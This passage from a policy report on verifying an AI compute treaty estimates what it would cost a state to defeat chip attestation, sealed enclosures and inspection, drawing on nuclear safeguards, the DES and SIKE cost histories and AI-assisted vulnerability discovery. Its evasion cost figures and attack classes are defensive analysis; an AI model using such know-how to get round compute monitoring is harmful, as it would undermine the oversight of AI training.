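Neither measure helps with a shared weakness that is missing from the list. Such a weakness can lower the total cost of evasion only so far, but only if the price of each separate layer is right. Any method that defeats all three layers also defeats the enclosures, so if defeating the enclosures costs at least $40 million, defeating everything does too. The most it can cost is $75 million, the sum of the separate prices. The cost of evasion with the stolen key is within these limits, but the key also showed that the separate prices of attestation and inspection were too high. A similar discovery about the enclosures would remove the lower limit.

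Schneier recommends passing an attack tree to other people so that they can add to it, over several months if necessary. Inspectors can make the search for attacks easier by looking for things that layers have in common. They can do this without knowing of any flaw. Safety engineers estimate the beta factor in much this way, with a structured checklist. For AI verification, the list would include chip suppliers, signing keys, technicians and the computers that analyse the evidence. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, for example, both layers that use external devices need small, physically secured computer clusters to analyse what the devices record. A back door in the chips of those clusters could defeat both layers.

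When inspectors find that two layers depend on the same thing, they can sometimes give each layer its own. At the invented site, they could use different keys for attestations and logs. If each key cost $12 million to steal and no single theft could obtain both, an evader would have to spend $24 million instead of $12 million to reduce the risk of detection to 0.64, and $64 million instead of $52 million to reduce it to 0.10.

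## What changes when the evader is a state?

An evader at the invented site pays $75 million to cut its risk of detection to 0.10, or $52 million if it can steal a key that two layers share. Either sum would deter most criminal groups, but a large government could cover it from a single agency's budget. A government can also get some of what it needs without buying it. But evading a treaty also takes rare skills, time and secrecy, which more money may not supply soon enough.

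### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides attackers into five classes of operational capacity by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats the definitions unchanged. The later report shows that RAND still uses the figures, but it isn't an independent check on them.

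| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1M | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10M | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
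| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1B | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Defeating all three layers at the invented site would take 7.5 percent of an OC5 budget, and the $600 million secret data centre would take 60 percent. An OC4 operation couldn't afford even the $15 million needed to defeat attestation. The site would therefore catch an OC4 evader with probability 0.946 and an OC5 evader with probability 0.10.

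Rating the site by class would hide most of this. The site stops OC4 and fails against OC5, so it would get the same rating as a site that cost $11 million to evade or one that cost $900 million. The OC5 budget is a hundred times the OC4 budget, so a dollar figure is much more informative for any site whose evasion cost falls between them.

At a market wage of $300,000 a year, the 100 people in an OC4 operation would cost $30 million, three times the operation's budget. A state may pay its staff much less, or pay them from another budget.

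Published figures for state spending on hacking are old and incomplete. In 2013 the *Washington Post*, using documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the US National Security Agency had budgeted $25.1 million that year to buy software vulnerabilities. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for the US Defense Department's cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. It also cites an alleged $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea's cyber operations. The invented $75 million is about three times the NSA's purchasing budget, little more than 1 percent of the Defense Department's total, and 9 to 19 percent of North Korea's alleged annual spending.

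AI companies spend on a similar scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. A government willing to spend that much on computing would probably not give up a forbidden training run over another $75 million.

The leading states can run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level, with a budget of $10 million each, but they run only a handful at OC5, where the budget is $1 billion. Which budget a treaty violation gets therefore depends on how much the government wants it, and inspectors can't learn that from published spending.

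### What a state can get without buying it

Security analysts often rate a system by what an attack on it would cost, for example $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. RAND warns that such figures are misleading when the attacker is a state. States develop tools and maintain them for repeated use, so one more operation costs them far less than building the capability did.

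The estimate for the sealed enclosures included $2 million for a laboratory, but a state that already has a suitable one for testing its own chips would pay almost nothing for this. It may also already employ the engineers, but if it takes them off other work, it loses that work. Their salaries may be a poor measure of the loss, since a government might give up an important intelligence operation to free six people.

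A state can also use its legal powers. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal a model secretly, and it cautions that companies are much harder to protect from a state that operates against them on its own soil. A state evading a treaty at home has that advantage from the start. The data centre's operator, its electricity supplier and the customs service all answer to the cheating government, which can order the operator to admit government technicians at night and the electricity supplier to alter its records.

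China's 2021 rule requiring software flaws to be reported to its industry ministry is a documented example of a state obtaining by law what others have to pay for. If someone reported a suitable flaw in the firmware that produces attestations, the government would learn of it without paying to find it. At the invented site, this could save up to $5 million, the fixed cost of defeating attestation. The rule is not evidence that the ministry passes flaws to hackers, and a reported flaw may be useless for evading a treaty. But a verifier who assumed that the Chinese government had to pay market prices for such flaws would be ignoring the ones it could get through mandatory reporting.

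States can also plant or recruit people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research ideas from an AI company, including bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired. The experts at their workshop consistently treated recruiting and manipulating people as the most serious category of threat. Under a treaty, the targets would include the inspectors and the companies that make the seals. A planted employee could provide the warning, mentioned earlier, that inspectors will soon be short of computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such agents hard to detect, and their main defence is to divide information so that no single insider can obtain all of it. An inspectorate could similarly keep the designers of its seals from knowing its inspection schedule.

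Some methods may be available only to states. RAND's experts scored 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, and the scores imply that eight are probably feasible for OC4 or OC5 operations but not for weaker attackers. A method that only states can use is unlikely to have a market price that an analyst could look up.

At the invented site, these advantages would reduce the cost of evasion but not eliminate it. Of the $75 million, $35 million is for developing the methods and $40 million is for applying them to 10,000 chips. A state that got every method free would still have to apply them. Labour at $150 an hour accounts for $24 million of the $40 million, and technicians in a government workshop might cost a fifth of that, which would bring the total to about $21 million.

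Market prices can also understate what evasion would cost a state. Schechter's cost to break assumes the most efficient attacker anywhere, but some of the best specialists in seals may live in countries that would never let them work for the evader. A state that has to train its own people and, because of export controls, buy equipment through intermediaries may pay several times what an open buyer would.

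### Specialists and time

Eight simultaneous attempts to find a way into the enclosures, each with six engineers and a one-in-four chance of success, require 48 engineers. Suppose the state has only 12 engineers who know the subject and whom it trusts with the secret. It can run two attempts at once, and the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.75^2, or 44 percent. The chance is the same whether the project has $10 million or $1 billion. Another year would allow two more attempts and raise the chance to 68 percent, but the violation would then take three years instead of two.

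Hiring more people may not help a state in time. Sandia's difficulty scale equated state-level skill with several years of training, such as an advanced degree, so engineers who began training when the state decided to cheat wouldn't be ready until after the violation was supposed to end. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an OC5 operation partly by infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, which even a rich government couldn't buy in two years if it had never built them.

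The cost to evade, C(q), describes the limits on a state less completely than those on a company that can hire on the open market. If the period T is short and specialists are scarce, a state may be unable to use an evasion path no matter how much money it has. An estimate for a particular state should include the assumed number of specialists as well as the cost in dollars.

### Why a larger effort is easier to notice

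In the example of the invented site, the chance that people reveal the violation is fixed at 10 percent. In reality it probably depends on how many people know. If each of n people who know has an independent 0.1 percent chance of exposing the violation, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Work on the enclosures | Technicians | Chance that one exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours per chip, over six months | 40 | 4% |
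| 16 hours per chip, over six months | 160 | 15% |
| 16 hours per chip, in one month | 960 | 62% |

The second and third rows take the same 160,000 hours of labour, so they cost the same in wages, but hurrying quadruples the evader's risk of exposure. That risk depends on how many people know about the work rather than the total hours they spend on it, because technicians still know about it after they finish. To keep the risk at 10 percent, an evader could tell no more than 105 people, and would need technicians skilled enough to work faster.

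Extra spending can help an evader even when it raises the risk of exposure. Going from four research teams to eight would add 24 people to the original 24 engineers and 160 technicians, raising the chance of exposure from about 17 to 19 percent. It would also cut the chance that every team fails from 32 to 10 percent, so most evaders would probably accept the added risk.

The results depend heavily on the 0.1 percent chance that any one person informs, which is an invented figure. If careful vetting brought it down to 0.01 percent, the risk that at least one of 960 technicians informs would be only 9 percent. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, and they may not. A military unit that lives on a closed base is less likely to produce an informant than the same number of civilian technicians, but one quarrel inside it could produce several.

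Purchases can also expose a state's evasion. If a state orders hundreds of machines for editing circuits, the few companies that make them will notice, and so will any government that controls their export. A state with a large chip industry can partly disguise the order by claiming that the machines are for ordinary factories.

There is evidence that states can keep large operations secret. Many national security experts RAND interviewed had observed that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. An analyst who relied only on detected attacks would therefore underestimate what states can do.

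This is a serious objection to the idea that large projects expose themselves, but it applies less strongly to treaties. The victim's government can find an attack without the newspapers reporting it, and a treaty only needs another government to detect the evasion. A hacking team can also work in its own offices, whereas a treaty evader has to open enclosures that inspectors will later examine, in a building where whistleblower programmes may reach the staff. And secrecy that has lasted for years can end suddenly. In 2013, information from one contractor allowed the *Post* to report that American spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

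### Altering one chip or a whole production run

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that even a state's resources achieve little when it has to repeat an attack on every chip. Ansari sorts evaders into three tiers. Commercial companies mostly look for weak firmware or flaws in the way a chip checks its licence. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack selected chips physically, for instance by disturbing the voltage or working out a secret key from a chip's power consumption. States have laboratories where they can open a chip, probe its wiring and alter its circuits with an ion beam.

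Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to alter or probe thousands of chips one at a time. A more serious danger is a back door that the state inserts while a company is designing, manufacturing or packaging the chips, because it would reach every chip in the production run. In the formula F + u·n, the back door has a high fixed cost F and a per-unit cost u close to zero.

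If chips had Petrie's proposed off-switch, unlocking 10,000 of them in a year would take about 950 ion-beam machines, using the earlier guess of ten minutes per security block. At an assumed $2 million each, the machines would cost $1.9 billion, nearly twice an OC5 budget. But nobody has measured how long a block takes. At one minute per block, the evader would need 95 machines costing $190 million, which a leading state could afford.

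The argument is weaker for layers outside the chip. Defeating the 10,000 enclosures at the invented site would take 160 technicians six months, well within the capacity of an OC5 operation with 1,000 people. TEE.fail reports extracting an attestation key in about 15 minutes, and Johnston's team could defeat the median commercial seal in 43 seconds. Attacks this quick can be repeated thousands of times. Ansari's conclusion holds for editing circuits inside chips, but inspectors shouldn't extend it to seals or to the processors that relay a chip's reports.

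Ansari proposes a different standard of protection for each kind of evader. For companies and groups outside government, circumvention should cost more than compliance. For states, an attack need only leave evidence that inspectors can find later by examining the chips, cutting some open or noticing inconsistencies in a chip registry. Ansari models this second standard on nuclear inspection, which doesn't try to make misuse of a plant physically impossible.

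Requiring a high chance of detection is a reasonable response to state budgets. Raising the cost of evading a layer from $40 million to $80 million won't stop a government that can spend $1 billion, but a high chance of detection may. This standard still requires a cost estimate, because a state can also spend money on hiding the evidence. A claim that a seal is tamper-evident means little without some idea of how much it would cost to open the seal without leaving a trace.

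Evidence of tampering is also harder to find for the attack that Ansari considers most serious, a back door added at the factory. The chip has an unbroken seal and a correct registry entry, so inspectors would have to cut chips open and compare them with a design they trusted. They would need to open only a few if the whole production run has the back door. But a few altered transistors are hard to recognise among 80 billion, particularly if someone also changed the reference design.

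The cost of inserting a back door also differs between states. Ansari notes that, as of 2023, three companies made nearly all of the most advanced chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A government whose own companies design or manufacture the chips could pressure them or place people inside them. Any other government would have to infiltrate a foreign company. The same attestation layer may therefore cost one treaty party $5 million to defeat and another several hundred million, so a single rating would be wrong for at least one of them.

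### Cost in nuclear analysis

Nuclear analysts have long had to assess evaders with the resources of a state. One method comes from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on new reactor designs. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* rates each route to a weapon on six measures without combining them into one score. Two of the measures are the type of nuclear material the state would obtain and how efficiently inspectors could use their resources. The other four have the following example scales.

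| Rating | Technical difficulty: chance of failure | Cost: share of annual military budget | Time | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–5% | 0–5% | Under 3 months | 0–5% |
| Low | 5–25% | 5–25% | 3 months to 1 year | 5–25% |
| Medium | 25–75% | 25–75% | 1 to 10 years | 25–75% |
| High | 75–95% | 75–100% | 10 to 30 years | 75–95% |
| Very high | 95–100% | Over 100% | Over 30 years | 95–100% |

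To rate cost, the analyst adds up the cost of every step, spreads the total over the length of the project and divides the annual figure by the state's military budget. The total includes the cost of any changes the state makes to a declared plant to defeat inspection, but not the price of the plant itself. The cost to evade at the invented site likewise excludes the price of the chips already installed.

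The forum suggests military budgets of about $2 billion a year for a state that has only reactors and $20 billion for one that also produces or reprocesses nuclear fuel. The largest military powers spend many times more. If we assume these two budgets and a two-year project, the evasion paths at the invented site would rate as follows.

| Evasion path | Cost per year | With a $2B military budget | With a $20B military budget |
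|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating all three layers | $37.5M | 1.9%, very low | 0.2%, very low |
| Secret data centre | $300M | 15%, low | 1.5%, very low |

Evasion would have to cost the richer state $5 billion a year to get even a "medium" rating. Dividing cost by budget is a sensible way to judge whether a state can afford a path, and by this measure the richer state could easily afford both. But the bands are so wide that a path costing $75 million gets the same rating as one costing eight times as much, and inspectors need to see that difference to decide which layer to improve.

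#### A test on an imaginary reactor site

The Generation IV International Forum's *Overview of PR&PP Case Study for the Example Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor* (2011) describes applying the method to an imaginary site with four reactors and a plant for recycling their fuel. The evader was the state that owned the site, a developed industrial country that wanted enough plutonium for at least one weapon. The summary of results covers four cases.

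| Path | Technical difficulty | Time | Cost | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing plutonium-bearing metal in a container for fuel-assembly parts | Low | Medium | Very low | Medium |
| Removing the same metal in a container for recovered uranium | Low | Medium | Very low | High |
| Secretly irradiating uranium in the standard reactor | Medium | Medium | Very low | Low to high |
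| The same, with a different reactor core | Medium | Medium | Very low | Low to high |

The cost rating was the same for every path, so it could not help anyone choose between them. The analysts also divided the third path into eleven steps, from acquiring uranium to recovering plutonium at a secret plant. Cost was very low at every step, while the detection probability ranged from very low for acquiring the uranium to possibly high for assembling the dummy fuel. An inspector deciding which step to watch would learn much more from the detection probability.

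This is evidence that cost can be a poor way to compare paths when the evader is an industrial state that already owns the main equipment. The evidence is limited because the plant was imaginary and the ratings were expert judgements. The scores for technical difficulty and detection probability are both subjective probabilities, so they have the same weakness as a panel's guess about a seal.

The case study also didn't calculate anything like C(q). The analysts gave each path one cost and one detection rating, and did not estimate how much more the state would have to spend to lower the detection probability to a chosen level. The method could be adapted to estimate this, because it treats each way of concealing a violation as a separate path. An analyst could list versions of one path with increasingly expensive concealment, then plot their costs against their detection probabilities to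 get an evasion cost curve.

The measures depend on one another. The Generation IV International Forum gives the example of a state that tries to build a reliable weapon from the less suitable plutonium that power reactors produce. The project becomes more expensive, slower, more difficult and easier to detect. The extra money helps solve technical problems without improving secrecy. Similarly, an AI evader that had to train a model across ten small hidden sites might face higher costs, a longer training run and more people who knew about it.

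#### When detection doesn't end the violation

A state can also respond to detection by leaving the treaty and finishing the work openly, which few other evaders can do. Nuclear analysts call this breakout. The reactor study distinguished three plans: break out at once, cheat secretly and break out only if detected, or cheat secretly until a date fixed in advance.

Breakout shortens the time an AI evader has to stay hidden. In the earlier example, a six-month training run has a 20 percent risk of exposure at each monthly inspection, so an evader that has to stay hidden throughout faces a 74 percent risk of exposure. If the other parties would need two months to stop the training after discovering it, detection in the last two months comes too late. The evader then has to survive only four inspections, and its risk of being stopped is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent. An analyst who calculated the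 cost of hiding the run for all six months would overestimate what this state has to spend.

#### Acquisition path analysis

The IAEA's planning method, acquisition path analysis, doesn't use the evader's costs. As the IAEA (2014) describes it, the method identifies the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material for a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect each step along these paths.

*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) lists four stages. Analysts gather information about the state's nuclear capabilities, identify acquisition paths, assess the steps along each one, and estimate how long each path would take. No stage calls for an estimate of what a path would cost.

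The agency then decides which steps deserve the most attention. The IAEA says it considers the state's technical capabilities, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors can detect each step, and how many paths include it. It mentions cost-effectiveness only for its own spending. It also avoids judging whether the state intends to follow any path, and estimating what the state would be willing to pay would come close to doing so.

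The scoring system for nuclear path analysis by Listner and colleagues, described earlier, rates each step for cost as well as technical difficulty and time. But the organisation that inspects states chose to assess technical capability and time, not cost, probably because a government that wants a weapon can usually find the money, and because inspectors can use an estimate of time to decide how often to visit.

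Time may be no easier to estimate than cost. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence, and found that estimates of how long a path would take can be very uncertain and open to bias. For AI verification, estimating how long it would take to develop a way to defeat a seal would depend on the same unmeasured chance of success as estimating the cost.

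## How quickly does a cost estimate go out of date?

Estimates of the time and money needed to evade verification depend on current prices and methods, and an evader can wait for lower prices or better methods. A known attack usually gets cheaper gradually as equipment prices fall, and inspectors can allow for that. But a new method can suddenly make an expensive attack almost free.

### A gradual decline: the DES cipher

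The US government proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1975 as a cipher for general use. It has a 56-bit key, so an attacker can break it by trying all 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) keys. Cryptographers spent two decades estimating what a machine to do this would cost. The figures below come from *Foreword by Whitfield Diffie to Cracking DES* (1998) and Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. The last column multiplies the price by the time in days.

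| Year | Machine | Price | Time per key | Price of finding one key a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Diffie's first estimate | $650M | 1 week | $4.6 billion |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20M | 1 day | $20M |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1M | 3.5 hours | $146,000 |
| 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation's working machine | Under $250,000 | 4.7 days on average | Under $1.2M |

The steepest fall was more than 200-fold in only two years. Diffie and Martin Hellman were refining the estimate during that time, so better analysis probably contributed much more to the fall than cheaper chips did. Over the next 16 years the price fell about 137-fold, halving roughly every 27 months.

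The 1998 machine looks like a step backwards in the last column because it was small and most of its budget went on research and design that nobody would have to pay for again, according to the *DES Key Search Project*. Wiener's $1 million leaves out $500,000 for design. His smallest machine would have cost $600,000 with design included, so the minimum cost of a machine had more than halved by 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had also built its machine, while the earlier ones were only designs. EFF's *Cracking DES* explains that the group wanted to refute officials who claimed that decrypting one message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. The machine won a public contest in 56 hours, with some luck, because it found the key a quarter of the way through the search.

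Forecasts could also overestimate the decline. In 1981 Robert Jueneman predicted that by 1985 half a million dollars would buy a machine that found a key every hour. At that rate, a machine that found one key a day would cost about $21,000, a seventh of what Wiener calculated for 1993.

Volunteers had already broken DES keys without buying a machine, by using computers scattered around the internet. This took five months in 1997 and 39 days in early 1998. Diffie points out that the method works for contests but not for anyone who has to keep the search private. A treaty evader also needs secrecy, so the cheapest public demonstration of an attack may depend on help that an evader can't ask for.

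### A sudden collapse: SIKE

SIKE was an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Longa, Wang and Szefer, in *The Cost to Break SIKE*, estimated its strength in 2021 by giving an imaginary attacker a fixed budget B. The attacker divides it between m processors and w units of memory, which cost c_m and c_w each:

B = m·c_m + w·c_w

The rating is the shortest time in which any such division breaks the scheme. For the smallest standard version of SIKE, an attacker with $1 billion at 2020 prices would have needed 2^59 years, or more than 500 quadrillion. For this unusually thorough estimate, Longa and colleagues designed the processors, built a prototype and collected 20 years of chip and memory prices. They also projected prices to 2040 and found that an attacker with the same budget would still need 2^51 years.

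Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a much smaller "toy" version of SIKE. According to Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021), the prize opened in June 2021, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru claimed it on 22 July 2022. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that their method solved the prize problem in under five minutes on a single processor core. The method broke the smallest standard version in less than an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. SIKE had just advanced to the fourth round of the American competition to choose new encryption standards.

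If costs had fallen at the rate Longa and colleagues projected, it would have taken about 180 years before $1 billion could buy a break that runs in one hour. Better data on chip prices would not have helped them, because Castryck and Decru used a different attack from the one Longa and colleagues had priced.

SIKE had a visible weak point, because its users publish some extra information related to their secret keys. Longa and colleagues noted that nobody had yet managed to exploit this information. The new attack used it, according to the abstract quoted in *SIKE Broken* (Schneier, 2022). Longa and colleagues had also acknowledged that estimating the cost of the best known attack can overstate security if someone finds a better one. They considered this risk acceptable for a problem that researchers understood well, and cited SIKE's fairly stable history. The underlying design had been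 public since 2011.

Even a careful estimate based on known methods therefore measures only what those methods cost. Similarly, the prize going unclaimed for 13 months showed only that nobody had found a better method and reported it. Estimates for treaty seals and AI attestation are probably more likely to collapse in this way than SIKE's was, since fewer people have studied them, and for less time. A safety margin offers little protection, because even a billionfold margin would not have saved SIKE. A separate layer that doesn't depend on the same assumption would help more.

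One case doesn't show how often cost estimates collapse. Trying every key was still the practical way to break DES when EFF built its key-search machine, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman designed one.

### AI and the cost of finding software flaws

AI has recently made finding software flaws much cheaper. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic, 7 April 2026) gives the most detailed figures from a laboratory. All the costs below are for Claude Mythos Preview.

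| Target | Work | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | About 1,000 searches | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Several hundred searches | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| Linux | An exploit built from a known flaw, in half a day | Under $1,000 | Full control for someone who already has an account |
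| Linux | An exploit built from two known flaws, in under a day | Under $2,000 | The same |

The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand searches would succeed. If the "several dozen" findings numbered 36, each cost about $550 on average, including the failed searches, though many of them were less serious.

RAND's median time for turning a known flaw into an exploit is 22 days, which comes to about $18,000 in wages. The model's Linux exploits were comparable work and cost a ninth to an eighteenth as much. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice, because the model failed on nearly half of the 40 flaws it attempted, and the prices exclude pay for the staff who set up the work and spent days checking the results.

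Some attacks failed. After several thousand searches of Linux, the model had not built a working exploit that could be used remotely, because an attacker must get past several defences in turn. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers separate but could not turn it into an exploit. The published prices are for successful attacks, and nobody knows what the failed ones would have cost to complete.

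A new model can make a cost estimate obsolete within weeks. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a newer model, produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment, which left out some of the browser's defences.

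*The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports the cost of using AI models to find one flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. One model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the flaw. Another found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September the cost had fallen to $4.24. A tenfold fall in two months would mean that the cost was halving about every 18 days. But Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, the series covers a single flaw, and the testers knew there was something to find. A treaty body should not use this rate, but the result is a reason for an independent laboratory to repeat the test on many flaws.

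Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, examines the results of this searching. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports the main findings. Public disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate of exploitation rose by about two thirds. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

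These figures are counts and don't measure cost. Disclosures would also rise if people searched more, and many of this year's came from a handful of vendors. Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers exploiting published flaws faster rather than to a surge in zero-days, and suggests that they may be using AI to study patches. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined within a week. Attackers have probably begun using AI to find new flaws too. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI.

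### Half-days, and why price and cost can separate

Even if finding flaws is getting cheaper, exploit prices may not fall at the same rate, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for the security firm Margin Research. A zero-day is valuable largely because nobody else knows about it. A "half-day" is a flaw that the maker still doesn't know about, but in software that AI models search so heavily that somebody else will probably find it soon. Its holder may lose it to a patch or discover that a rival has it too. Buyers may also believe that they can generate their own exploits. d'Antoine expects supply to swing quickly between too much and too little, but offers no price data to support this.

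AI can change the price of an exploit by a different amount than the cost of finding one. As an invented example, suppose an exploit is worth $50,000 a month to its holder, and each month there is a probability d that somebody else finds the flaw and makes the exploit useless. The exploit lasts 1/d months on average, so it is worth $50,000/d. If AI raises d from 2 to 20 percent, that value falls tenfold, from $2.5 million to $250,000. Over the same period, the cost of finding such a flaw might fall a hundredfold, from $200,000 to $2,000. Cost and price can also move in opposite directions. If the maker used AI to remove all the easy flaws, finding another could cost more, while buyers paid less for it because they expected it to be short-lived.

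A flaw's short life also matters to a treaty evader, who may need to forge attestations for six months. With d at 2 percent, a flaw has an 89 percent chance of lasting that long, so an evader needs two flaws for a better than 90 percent chance that at least one will last. With d at 20 percent, a single flaw has only a 26 percent chance, and the evader needs eight to pass 90 percent. At the costs above, the evader's bill falls from $400,000 to $16,000, a 25-fold drop that an inspector could not have worked out from the price of a flaw alone.

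### How far this reaches hardware

Attestation is the verification layer most exposed when software flaws become cheaper to find, because it depends on firmware and cryptographic code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. It could also search closed-source programs for flaws by first reconstructing their source code. In widely used cryptography libraries, it found mistakes that could let an attacker forge certificates, the kind of credential attestation relies on.

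AI does less to reduce the cost of physical work. A model can suggest ways to open an enclosure, but somebody still has to buy samples, ruin them and open thousands of enclosures by hand. Suppose AI cut the cost of research labour at the invented site by 90 percent and changed nothing else. Research labour accounts for $7.2 million of the $10 million fixed cost of defeating the enclosures. Suppose also that it accounts for all of the fixed costs of defeating attestation and inspection.

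| Layer | Cost to defeat before | Cost to defeat after |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | $15M | $10.5M |
| Sealed enclosures | $40M | $33.5M |
| Inspection with re-running of logged work | $20M | $2M |
| All three | $75M | $46M |

The total falls by 39 percent, much less than the 90 percent fall in research costs. An evader who wants a low risk of detection still has to pay for the enclosures. But one who accepts a 0.82 risk of detection can defeat only inspection, for $2 million instead of $20 million. The secret data centre still costs about $600 million, since AI has little effect on the price of chips and buildings.

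Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that block an attack from defences that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken considerably, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. This applies to work done on a computer, but the 16 hours of skilled handwork per chip will get cheaper only with better tools or practice. Hardware attacks can still become cheaper without AI, as the memory interposers that broke server attestation did.

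### Defenders can search first

The inspectorate can use the same models before it installs anything. If $20,000 pays for a thousand searches of an operating system, a treaty body could afford to search its attestation firmware many times and fix the flaws it finds. An evader with the same model would then have only the remaining flaws to look for. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. Writing for Google, deSouza (2026) makes the same prediction in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. Both predictions come from companies that sell AI, but the reasoning is plausible because a developer can remove a flaw before an attacker sees the product.

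The advantage depends on repairs keeping up with the discovery of flaws. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Inspectors can't patch a flaw in a chip's circuits, so the search for such flaws has to happen before manufacture. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Both Linux exploits started from public descriptions of flaws that developers had already fixed. A state that runs its own data centre could delay an update and exploit the flaw in the meantime, so inspectors should stop accepting attestations from old firmware soon after a fix appears.

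### Dating and revising an estimate

Every estimate should include its date and the tools it assumes. For the enclosures, the label might read: "$40 million for 10,000 enclosures, December 2026, assuming published methods, AI models on general sale and 100 practice samples per attempt; revise by June 2027." The label specifies models "on general sale" because some models are restricted. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A state with a stronger model than the public has may face a lower cost, which the inspectorate should estimate separately.

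The revision date should depend on how fast the cost is falling and how much of a fall the inspectorate can tolerate. If the cost starts at C₀ and halves every h years, it reaches a minimum acceptable level X after

t = h · log₂(C₀/X)

years. Suppose the enclosures cost $40 million to defeat today, the parties want that figure to stay above $10 million, and the chips will be in service for five years.

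| Cost halves every | Years until $40M falls to $10M | Starting cost needed to last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 27 months, as for DES from 1977 to 1993 | 4.5 | $47M |
| 12 months | 2 | $320M |
| 6 months | 1 | $10.2 billion |

At the DES rate, a slightly stronger enclosure would last as long as the chips. If costs halved every six months, no realistic enclosure would last that long, and the parties would have to plan for replacements from the start. The calculation should treat research and handwork separately, since they are unlikely to get cheaper at the same rate.

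No formula can predict when a collapse like SIKE's will happen, so some events should trigger an early revision. These include a published attack on similar hardware, a serious patch to the firmware, and the release of a much stronger AI model. The inspectorate could also keep a private set of firmware with known flaws, run each new model on it, and record how much it costs to find the flaws. After a few years, it could use its own measured rate of decline in the formula.

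A revised estimate is useful only if the inspectorate can act on it. Diffie predicted in 1998 that people would go on using the DES encryption standard for decades, however insecure, because they had invested so much in equipment that used it. An inspectorate with seals on thousands of servers could likewise be left relying on insecure seals unless the treaty parties agree beforehand on who will pay for replacements and how soon they must be installed.

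## Is a cost figure more robust than a detection probability?

A measure is robust here if a plausible error in the estimate would not change the treaty parties' decision. They have to decide whether they can rely on their verification to deter a violation or need to strengthen it.

Estimates of either measure could be far off. Chuang and colleagues built their memory interposer set-up for less than a hundredth of what earlier work had estimated, so a tenfold error in the estimated cost of defeating an untested layer is plausible. A panel might also put an evader's risk of detection at 50 percent when it is really 10 percent. Comparing the effects of these errors requires a rule for how the evader's choice depends on cost and the risk of detection.

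### The evader's rule

A government that treats cheating as an investment goes ahead if

**(1 − q)V − C(q) − qL > 0**

Here V is the value of undetected cheating (in the definition of C(q), V was the violation itself), and L is what the government loses if inspectors catch it cheating. As before, q is the probability of detection and C(q) is the cost to evade. The left side equals V − C(q) − q(V + L), because a government that gets caught loses L and does not gain V.

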